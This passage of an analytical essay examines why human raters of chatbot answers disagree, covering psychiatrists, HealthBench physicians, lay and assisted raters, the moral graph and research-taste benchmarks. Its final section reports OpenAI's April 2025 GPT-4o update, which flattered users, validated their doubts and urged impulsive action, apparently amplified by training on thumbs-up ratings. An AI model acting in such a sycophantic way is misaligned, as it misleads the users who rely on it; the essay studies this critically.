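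These outlooks affected the scores for boundaries, which measured how clearly an answer explained the chatbot's limits and when to seek professional help. C gave high marks only if an answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, and C gave 332 of the 360 (92%) a score of 2. A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A scored 4.

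Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging the psychiatrists' scores produces a compromise that none of them believes in. They also doubt that more training or discussion would help, because agreement would require one psychiatrist to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy.

### Strict scoring and an unclear guide

The statistics overstate how much the psychiatrists disagreed about which answers were better. Both alpha and the version of the intraclass correlation in the table count a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. If one rater scores three answers 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter rater scores them 1, 2 and 3, alpha is 0 even though both rank the answers in the same order. If each rater's scores were closer together, with the same difference in strictness, alpha would be negative.

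Preference learning usually relies on comparisons, so a rater's constant strictness cancels out. On boundaries, C would have no preference between most pairs of answers, because when 92% of answers have the same score, about 85% of pairs are ties.

The intraclass correlation for boundaries is tiny but positive, which means the psychiatrists' scores tended slightly to rise and fall together. This conflicts with Jafari and colleagues' interpretation of the negative alpha, which is that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low.

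But differences in strictness can't explain all of the disagreement. On active listening, the three averages were within 0.4 points of one another, yet the intraclass correlation was only 0.295. The psychiatrists must have disagreed about which answers showed good listening, unless the answers were so alike that small random differences accounted for most of the variation in scores.

The scoring guide probably made the disagreement worse. For boundaries, an answer scored 2 if it had no disclaimer and strayed into diagnosis or treatment plans. A score of 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation to seek professional care where needed. An answer that refers the user to a doctor but doesn't state that it comes from an AI fits neither description. Rater A gave credit for the referral, while Rater C marked the answer down for the missing statement. Scoring the referral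 and the statement separately might have removed much of the gap, even if no rater changed their views.

The psychiatrists would still have disagreed about whether a chatbot must always say that it is an AI. That is a policy question, which a developer can settle openly, in Coyne's terms either by extending its own judgment or by giving a representative panel authority, but not by averaging A's 4 and C's 2.

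The paper may also be wrong to describe C as the strictest psychiatrist overall. According to the text, higher scores on the two harm factors mean more harm, which would make C the most worried of the three. But the printed guide gives a 5 to answers with no foreseeable harm and a 1 to those likely to cause death or irreversible harm. The guide is more plausible, because all three psychiatrists' averages were close to 4 or higher, which by the text's definition would mean they thought typical answers extremely dangerous. If the guide is right, C was demanding about boundaries and empathy but saw less danger in the answers than A or B did.

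Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, can't represent their profession. They judged single replies rather than whole conversations, and B pointed out that raters have to imagine the patient and may imagine different people. Agreement also varied by chatbot, and GPT-5's answers caused the most disagreement about boundaries. Jafari and colleagues fairly describe their result as an existence proof. It shows that trained specialists can disagree this much after practising together, but not how often they do.

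### Physicians, clinicians and business experts

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well chatbots answer health questions, provides much more data. Physicians read an answer and a written criterion, then marked whether the answer met it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians.

The physicians split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, nearly all of which had only two judges. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Agreement on 77.5% therefore corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36. Borgohain and Mariathas also quote HealthBench's creators, who put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%. That whole range is below 77.5%, so the creators evidently measured agreement differently.

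Strictness mattered far less among the physicians than among the psychiatrists. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and removing the seven most unusual physicians' votes lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. One likely reason is that a yes-or-no question about a single criterion leaves less room for personal scoring habits than a five-point scale.

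Missing information mattered more. For 8,526 cases, physicians had separately recorded what kind of uncertainty the user's question involved:

| Uncertainty in the user's question | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Surprisingly, unsettled medical evidence made no difference to how much physicians disagreed. Perhaps they can agree that an answer should admit the evidence is unsettled, but agree less easily on advice for a patient whose age and medicines they have to guess. This fits B's remark about imagining different patients. However, the kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas could not explain most of the rest by specialty, the wording of the criteria or anything else they tested.

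OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognize distress and guide people towards support. The clinicians who rated the model's answers agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, according to the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2025).

How good this agreement is depends on how often they approved of an answer. If they were choosing between acceptable and unacceptable and called half the answers acceptable, chance agreement would be 50%, and the range corresponds to kappas of 0.42 to 0.54. If they called 80% acceptable, chance agreement would be 68%, and the kappas would be only 0.09 to 0.28.

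For *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), three researchers in language processing and six people from the IT industry scored business proposals that AI systems had written from patents. Lin and colleagues then tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's exact scores. Before any adjustment, the model matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's only 2%, which suggests that the experts had very different scoring habits.

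The researchers also asked the experts to write down how they assigned scores. When they adjusted the model using these criteria and each expert's background, its accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts and rose for only one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They also note that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so some may have been justifying earlier decisions. A third possibility is that a small model handles long instructions badly. Whatever the reason, developers who pay specialists to write criteria should check that the specialists prefer answers that meet those criteria.

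### Lay raters in the United States and Germany

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. The answers came from a model without safety training, so some were offensive. Each participant rated five answers for toxicity, helpfulness, stereotyping, sensitivity and emotional awareness on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

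On average about three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases. That includes cases where the only difference was between "agree" and "strongly agree". Three people picking points on the scale at random would differ 96% of the time.

The differences between groups are more informative. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% higher on emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on the same measure than White participants did. Participants in their fifties found the answers 40.6% less helpful than those aged 18 to 30 did.

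These percentages come from a type of regression that normally measures changes in odds rather than in average scores. If 50% of women would call an answer toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that 45% of men would, which is a smaller difference than "18% less toxic" suggests.

Raters within the same demographic group also often disagree. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 within the political and ethnic groups. Recruiting equal numbers of men and women would correct for the average difference between them, but the raters would still often disagree.

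Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models on the ratings, handling disagreement in several ways. Models trained on every individual rating reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than models trained on the majority vote. This is plausible because a majority vote discards lone objections, as in the ibuprofen example. But the full set was also about three times as large (5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers), which may explain part of the improvement.

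Less toxic output also isn't the same as fair representation. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers for toxicity, so the result doesn't show that people in the minority would have found the models more acceptable.

OpenAI's 2025 survey of public views covered a wider range of people, and respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary account, reports 80% agreement among participants originally from more than 50 countries. An average of 80% could mean that everyone disagrees with a fifth of OpenAI's choices or that a fifth of people disagree with nearly all of them. OpenAI could find and change the unpopular choices in the first case, but in the second its choices would consistently go against the views of a particular group.

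In a follow-up that used the survey's prompts, OpenAI examined participants' ratings of individual criteria for a good answer. A positive rating meant the model should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant it should avoid doing so, and a number from 0 to 10 showed how much the participant cared. These ratings record how strongly participants felt, which choices between two answers do not. Participants could also add their own criteria, but other participants didn't see them, so the ratings don't show how many people would have shared those concerns.

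### When one rater gives two different scores

People often answer survey questions on which they have no settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers to some political questions bore little relation to their answers months earlier. The paper looks for the same problem in two datasets with scales of about 100 points. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot answers in their own conversations, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are.

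PRISM found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had scored nearly the same exchange twice. In 20% of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of the inconsistent pairs, the prompt, answer and model were identical. One person said "Hello" to a chatbot on three occasions and scored its routine greeting 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers sorted the 44 cases by their likely cause. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", in which the rater had no real preference, and 14 as "constructed preferences", which the rater had formed on the spot from whatever stood out. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. Four cases looked like carelessness or confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. These labels are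 the researchers' interpretations, since nobody asked the raters what they were thinking.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar prompts. This figure probably overstates the problem, because a rater has good reason to give different scores to two different answers to the same question. An appendix reports similar rates for 43,933 pairs, far more than the 683 near-duplicates, and the researchers appear to have matched these pairs only by prompt.

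PluriHarms compared prompts with similar wording. For three pairs it judged to have the same meaning, 71% of the raters' paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One rater scored two requests for help running a nuclear reactor unsafely as 100 and 0. But the first request mentioned ignoring alarms, and raters scored it 15 points higher on average, so many of them may have seen a real difference in danger.

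Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent raters change the overall verdict. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The paper reports that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

The appendix describes how the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The paper doesn't explain how these counts produce 18.6%. They add up to 28, which is 18.6% of about 150 prompts, so the percentage may combine both comparisons. If so, filtering out the less consistent raters changed only about 11%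 of verdicts.

A more serious problem is how the researchers measured consistency for this test. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, instead of repeating prompts. They counted a rater as less consistent the more their scores varied within a theme, relative to how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts.

One PluriHarms prompt asks where the chief executive of Goldman Sachs went to college, and another asks what personal details a school records about its pupils. If both count as privacy prompts, a rater who scores them 0 and 80 looks less consistent than one who gives every privacy prompt 60. The filter might therefore remove raters who distinguish well between harmless and harmful requests. The test shows that the choice of raters affects harm labels, but not that the remaining raters' labels are better.

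Experts also change their minds. When Lin and colleagues had experts rescore some of the business proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one. Lin and colleagues don't report how many scores there were, and these percentages could come from as few as eight, so this is weak evidence of how often experts change their minds. Borgohain and Mariathas cite another study, in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, abnormal cells that are hard to classify, the pathologists matched their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. No physician judged the same HealthBench case twice, so some of the disagreement between physicians there may also come from individuals who would have answered differently on another day.

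### Error, unclear tasks, taste and values

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the causes of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories and finds that most disagreements come from factors such as unclear tasks and answer style. It also finds that standard training encourages a chatbot to prefer one answer decisively even when people are divided.

For a developer deciding what to do about a disagreement, four broad causes are enough:

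| Cause | Example | What might reduce the disagreement | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Someone scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 | Checking facts, repeating questions, more careful raters | Correct the label or average several |
| Unclear task | Two psychiatrists imagine different patients | More context or a more exact criterion | Rewrite the question and ask again |
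| Taste | One person wants a short answer and another a long one | Usually nothing | Adapt the answer to the user |
| Values | Two psychiatrists disagree about whether a chatbot must always say it is an AI | Argument, perhaps, but rarely facts alone | Decide openly who should settle it |

Majority voting is a reasonable way to correct errors, provided the raters don't share the same mistake. It works badly for the other causes of disagreement. If 60% of raters imagine an adult patient and 40% imagine a child, the adult dose wins, and the result doesn't show that the patient's age was missing. If 60% of raters like short answers, everyone gets short answers, including people who prefer longer ones.

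The form of the question can also make raters look more divided than they are. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants which of three chatbot answers were acceptable for prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three participants judged each of the 107 prompts, and they could accept as many answers as they liked. They accepted more than one answer 70% of the time. If two people both find answers A and B acceptable but have to choose one, they may choose differently, and the developer will then record a disagreement even though neither objects to the other's choice.

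A forced choice can also make one answer look much more popular than the others. When the researchers kept a single winner for each prompt, the answer in position A won 57 times, B won 36 times and C won 14 times. Yet at least two of the three participants accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. The top answers were tied on 41% of prompts, so the tie-breaking rule affected the win counts.

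Chua and colleagues emphasize that 79% of prompts had more than one answer with majority support, but this can't show that participants shared considered views about which answers were acceptable. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they judged, and if they had accepted each one at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one answer with majority support. Their written reasons are better evidence of shared views. For example, two participants accepted an answer about showing solidarity with Gaza at work because it balanced moral principle against the risk to a career.

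The paper also gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. People who choose different dates may be answering slightly different questions, and an answer that explains both dates would probably satisfy most of them.

### What agreement statistics can't show

An agreement statistic measures how often raters differ but not why. Suppose that raters choose between two pieces of medical advice, A and B, and that any two of them agree 68% of the time. At least three different situations could produce this figure:

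| Situation | Two raters agree | One rater asked twice agrees | Two raters agree once the question gives the patient's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A, but each rater picks the wrong answer by accident 20% of the time | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 80% firmly prefer A and 20% firmly prefer B | 68% | 100% | 68% |
| 80% imagine an adult and choose A, while 20% imagine a child and choose B | 68% | 100% | 100% |

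In the first situation, more raters would give the developer a more reliable label. In the second, they would only measure the size of the minority more precisely. In the third, the developer should put the patient's age in the question.

Asking raters to label the same items a second time separates accidental errors from lasting differences in judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the first label and the repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% of the labels in a 10,000-label project would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

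Having raters score the same answers twice won't by itself reveal that they understand a question differently. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who takes it to mean comforting can each be consistent. Psychiatrist C, who scored boundaries as 2 on 92% of the answers, would probably have passed a consistency check easily. The researchers had to ask C to learn what those scores meant.

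## Experiments that give raters more information or help

Interviews can reveal a missing fact or a different outlook behind a rating, but only if raters know why they chose as they did. Researchers can also give raters the missing fact and see whether their ratings change. Informed-desire accounts suggest an experiment in which researchers brief one group of lay raters but not another, then compare both groups' ratings with the experts' ratings.

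### What each result would mean

Suppose that in the tablets case, 75% of lay raters and 10% of doctors choose the answer that says stopping is probably fine. If a briefing on the risk cut the lay raters' share to 15%, it would close 60 of the 65 percentage points between the groups. The disagreement would then look mostly factual, and a developer could hire doctors or brief lay raters and get much the same chatbot.

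Raters can also move towards the experts' view without understanding anything new. They may guess which answer the briefing's writer wants, or trust doctors. A third group of raters, told only which answer the doctors preferred, would show how far trust alone can move people. If 40% of that group still chose the first answer, trust would have moved them 35 points without their learning any medical facts.

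A better check is to ask raters a new question that depends on the same fact. Suppose a user whose cholesterol is now normal on medication wants to stop taking it. Raters who understood that normal readings can result from treatment should apply that here too, while raters who only deferred to the doctors about blood pressure will probably prefer the warmer answer again.

If raters and experts still disagree after the briefing, most likely the groups have different values or the experts have a skill that raters can't learn from being told facts. Telling crowdworkers that a fluent translation may be wrong, for example, doesn't teach them the German they need to check it. Researchers can test for a missing skill by seeing whether practice improves raters' answers to questions with known answers, and for different values by asking raters how large a risk they would accept. They should also quiz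 raters on the briefing, since some may not have taken it in.

Better-informed lay raters may even move away from the experts. Someone might agree with the doctors only because of a vague, mistaken fear that stopping the tablets would be fatal, and become more willing to stop after learning that stopping raises the risk of a stroke by 2 percentage points. Doctors might change their minds too, if they heard from patients how exhausting the tablets can be. Researchers would miss this if they briefed only the lay raters, so they should brief both groups.

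### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, gave people stories about changes of values instead of giving them facts. They wanted wise or experienced people to influence a chatbot without anyone deciding in advance who those people were. They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three requests to a chatbot. The requests came from a Christian girl considering an abortion who asks what she should do, a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

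The process worked as follows:

1. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider when answering the request. If the participant replied with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made in their own life.
2. The chatbot summarized the participant's value on a card, which listed what they pay attention to in such choices. The researchers used a language model to merge cards that expressed the same value.
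3. GPT-4 grouped related values and wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another.
4. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser.

If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. This produced a network of 85 values and 100 arrows, which they call a moral graph. In this study, one value is wiser than another if people who learn to choose by it no longer need the other. For example, participants judged that a parent who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser, because curiosity was a better way to reach the sense of achievement the parent had wanted all along.

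To rank the values, the researchers used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that itself ranks highly. In its usual form, the score of a value v is:

score(v) = (1 − d) / N + d × (sum of score(u) / arrows leaving u, over every value u with an arrow to v)

N is the number of values and d is usually 0.85. A value with no outgoing arrows shares its score equally among all the values. Suppose, in an invented network, that participants judge R wiser than both P and Q, and S wiser than R:

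| Value | Arrows pointing to it | Share of the total score |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 12.5% |
| Q | 0 | 12.5% |
| R | 2 | 33.8% |
| S | 1 | 41.2% |

R has more arrows, but S ranks higher because it receives much of R's score. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone for the best person they know and then following the referrals.

### Whether expertise rose to the top

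Klingefjord and colleagues tested the ranking on the abortion request, and counted people as experts if they had relevant life experience. They used a language model to search the interviews for participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. It found 60 conversations, which contained 20 different values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of the conversations, or about 13. As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this value rose to the top of the PageRank order, but it slipped slightly when they ranked values by direct votes.

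The researchers present this as some evidence that their process brings out expertise as more people take part. The evidence is very weak because it concerns one value in one scenario. Most of the 60 conversations produced other values, and the paper doesn't trace what happened to those. It also doesn't report how often participants without this experience voiced Informed Autonomy. If they voiced it just as often, expertise explains little of its rise.

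PageRank doesn't take experience into account either. In the invented network, S would come first whether the person who proposed it had faced the decision or had never thought about it. Experienced people's values can rank higher only if other participants recognize those values as wiser when they read about them.

Experienced people can also disagree. The paper includes an interview with a participant who once thought they were pregnant and "would have gotten an abortion" but now calls abortion murder. The chatbot summarized this participant's value as "Religious Adherence". The participant seems to have the kind of experience the researchers counted as expertise, yet voiced a very different value. Mill's test wouldn't obviously favour either value, since someone who has considered an abortion has not necessarily known life both with and without one.

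GPT-4's role is another problem, because it chose which changes of value to propose and the researchers instructed it to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Participants could reject a story, but a well-written one may have persuaded them. GPT-4 might also write a more convincing story about moving towards informed choice than about moving towards obedience to scripture. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result, and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by giving different participants equally polished stories about changes in opposite directions.

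Participants liked the process. About 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, even though many had seen others place a different value above it, and 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. These responses are an advantage if the aim is a result that people accept. They don't show that the winning values give better advice to someone considering an abortion, and the researchers had not yet tested a chatbot trained on the graph.

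### Search engines and AI assistants

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gave raters more practical help. They work at Skywork AI, a Chinese company, and wanted better labels for training reward models. In one experiment, the same raters labelled three similar sets of comparisons with different amounts of help. The researchers then trained a reward model on each set and averaged its scores on several benchmarks:

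| What the raters had | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the type of question and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and detailed rules for using them | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the raters relabelled anything, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain from the raters' unaided work is therefore too small to mean much, and the extra gain from the notes is only slightly larger than that difference. The full set of tools and rules led to a clearer improvement, but raters received the tools and rules together, so the experiment can't show how much either would have helped alone.

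Language models wrote the notes, so the raters' information could be wrong. People who checked 500 sets of notes agreed with the models 87% of the time about whether a question was objective or subjective. The instructions also told raters to judge by the qualities listed in the notes rather than by their own preferences. Liu and colleagues admit this may leave out minority preferences.

The experiment had no expert group, so it doesn't show whether the help brought the raters' judgments closer to those of experts. Liu and colleagues turned to AI tools partly because specialists are expensive. They found that non-specialists often couldn't tell which answer was better, and saw language models with tools as the only practical alternative to experts.

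### What the figures of 81% and 93% measure

Liu and colleagues also compared several ways of labelling with the labels their raters had already made under the full rules:

| Method | Agreement on objective questions | Agreement on subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models guided by people | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

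The figures of 81% for people alone and up to 93% for people with help measure agreement with earlier human labels, not with independently established facts. The raters who made those labels used search engines and AI assistants, which gives an advantage to methods that use similar tools. If an assistant had misled the original raters, a method that repeated the mistake would score better than a person who avoided it.

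The 87% and 93% figures are for language models labelling with guidance from people, not for people using an assistant. Liu and colleagues call these methods "human-guided LLM curation". In the 93% version, the models' input included earlier human labels for similar comparisons, so the models could imitate the raters' habits as well as learn which answers were correct.

Language models guided by people agreed with the earlier labels more often than people working without AI tools did, by 6 percentage points on objective questions but only 1 on subjective ones. Help with checking facts should produce roughly this pattern. Agreement on subjective questions rose further, to 84%, when the models saw examples, which could have taught them the raters' tastes.

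### When the assistant is wrong

A good assistant can raise a rater's accuracy while making the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose raters working alone answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and an assistant answers 900 correctly. Raters who always follow the assistant will get 100 more questions right. But if their mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's, they will also get about 80 of the 100 questions the assistant misses wrong when they would have answered them correctly on their own.

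Hiring more raters won't help if they all follow the same assistant. If five independent raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote will be right 94% of the time. If all five defer to an assistant that is right 90% of the time, their vote will be right 90% of the time, and their perfect agreement will make the labels look more accurate than they are.

Liu and colleagues forbade raters from relying entirely on a language model and made them responsible for the final judgment. But for many objective questions, language models marked each answer correct or incorrect before a rater saw it. Raters spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each comparison, and a rater who took ten seconds had little time to do more than accept the mark. The paper doesn't report how often raters overruled the marks.

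Knowing the subject probably makes people less likely to defer, as it seemed to with Hwang and colleagues' experts. Lay raters, the people developers most want to help, may defer more often.

Developers can measure whether raters defer too much to an assistant by deliberately including some wrong suggestions on questions with gold labels. If raters do worse on these questions than raters with no assistant, they are deferring too much. The form of the help probably matters too. Raters can check a suggestion that points to a particular sentence and cites a source, but they can only accept or reject a bare verdict.

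### Discussion between raters

Raters can also get information from each other. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. This was sensible, because two people who have just talked may agree out of politeness.

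The researchers report that agreement rose from 53% to 68%. That figure combines the effect of discussion with a second change, which was to keep only judgments that a researcher had marked as strongly confident:

| Judgments compared | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |
| Strongly confident judgments only | 59% | 68% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement across all the judgments. Agreement among the confident ones rose by 9 points, but with only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, the rise could be due to chance. In Baig and colleagues' breakdown, one researcher supplied 30 of the 58 confident preferences after discussion. That researcher's preferences agreed with the other pair's 62% of the time, compared with 59% for all the preferences the same researcher had given alone.

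Averaging two partners' pre-discussion scores produced 57% agreement, so discussion may have done more than cancel out random errors. Perhaps it helped people recognize which of their own judgments deserved confidence. A developer who uses discussion should therefore also ask raters how sure they are, and should not expect discussion to improve every label.

The recorded conversations offer more direct evidence about why experts disagree. Baig and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Fable 5, to summarize 129 disagreements and sort them by main cause:

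| Main cause | Share of disagreements | Would more information help? |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would work | 23% | Only if someone could test it |
| Different weights on importance, practicality and novelty | 21% | Probably not |
| Misreading the proposal | 17% | Yes |
| Not knowing about earlier research | 9% | Yes |
| Confusing text | 6% | Yes, if someone rewrote it |
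| Uncertainty about how far a proposal answered the question | 5% | Yes, with clearer instructions |
| Other | 19% | Unclear |

About a quarter of the disagreements came from misreading or from not knowing about earlier work, which a colleague can quickly correct. Nearly as many came from different views about what makes research worthwhile. The proportions could be quite different for lay raters, who would presumably know fewer of the facts.

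Sharing a fact often doesn't settle a disagreement. In one of the recorded conversations, a researcher preferred a proposal because it was a simple first step and said they hadn't seen any relevant papers. The other researcher found it unoriginal and cited research that supported a different proposal. The first then gave the two proposals equal scores but still ranked their first choice slightly ahead, and the second kept the opposite ranking. Both now knew about the cited research, but they still disagreed about how much originality mattered.

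Baig and colleagues tested AI models as judges, and only Fable 5 improved with more thinking in both versions of the test. They kept 92 clear preferences for the test and estimate that human researchers would match 77% of them. Fable 5 matched 48% when set to think briefly and 60% when set to think as long as possible.

Extra information sometimes made the models less accurate. They gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Accuracy rose by 17 points when the researchers removed the question, but this test used only 18 pairs of proposals.

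### Tasks where models now beat experts

On TASTE, a model loses marks for disagreeing with the experts even when it is right. Researchers can avoid this problem when they can check the outcome directly. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this in *TasteVal* for eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. A person or an AI model designed the experiments, the same AI coding agent ran them all, and a program scored the results on data that the designer couldn't see.

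At least two human experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, meaning it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

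A developer training a model to design such experiments would have little reason to pay experts to say which of two plans looked better when running both would show which one scored higher. A check that is right 99% of the time has a log-odds weight of 4.60. Two independent experts who are each right 90% of the time have a combined weight of 4.39, so they should not overrule the check even if both disagree with it.

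In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether an improvement was real. They measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and they ignored any improvement smaller than that. The model rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake luck for progress. Experts could be more useful for checking whether a result is real than for predicting which plan will do better.

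Someone also has to decide what to measure. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick, reliable scoring and gave the models the problems to solve. When they hid the scoring method in four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few tasks, this could be due to chance, and the human experts had attempted only the version with visible scoring. Still, having to work out what counts as success makes a model's problem harder and much closer to ordinary research.

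Opus 5 did about as well as the best human attempts on those four tasks when it could see the scoring, but it was close to chance at predicting researchers' preferences in TASTE. It may be good at improving a score but poor at recognizing valuable safety research, or the safety researchers' preferences may be a poor guide to which proposals would succeed. Baig and colleagues didn't carry out the proposals, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

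Carrying out a proposed experiment wouldn't settle everything, because it can work and still not be worth doing. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), AI agents proposed 415 small experiments based on seven language-processing papers and ranked them. A separate agent then attempted all of them. Kanke still needed judges to decide which were valuable, and used three AI models, which rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The agents' top-ranked experiments matched the judges' favourite more often than random picks would, but Kanke couldn't show that they did better than choosing whichever experiment the agents had written first.

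Researchers can often check medical answers against patient outcomes, but this can be slow. A trial of whether stopping blood-pressure tablets leads to more strokes may take years, and a developer can't run one for every chatbot answer. Doctors who know the published trials can use them to judge a new answer within minutes, so their labels are worth paying for even though the trials are better evidence. Where trial results already exist for a question, the developer can also use them to check the doctors' labels.

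## What deployed systems show when user approval and expert review conflict

Once the public can use a chatbot, its users become raters too. They press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, pick one of two answers shown side by side, or come back the next day. These judgments cost the developer almost nothing, and users know their own circumstances, which paid raters have to imagine. But unlike a paid rater, a user who asks whether they behaved badly in a quarrel has a personal stake in the answer.

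### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

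By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they follow the Model Spec and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory, the feature that carries over details from a user's earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

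Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one. Adding the thumbs signal reduces that lead by 0.6 points, and another change reduces it by a further 0.6. The frank answer still scores 0.4 points higher after either change alone, but 0.2 points lower after both. Undoing either change would restore its lead, so neither is the sole cause.

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings, choices and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it, although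 its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI gave the users' ratings more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call".

The episode shows that users can approve of a model in a test and its developer can still decide to withdraw it within days. It is weaker evidence that training on users' approval made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account says more cautiously that the thumbs ratings "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account reports how the model behaved when trained with the other changes but without the thumbs signal, which would settle the question.

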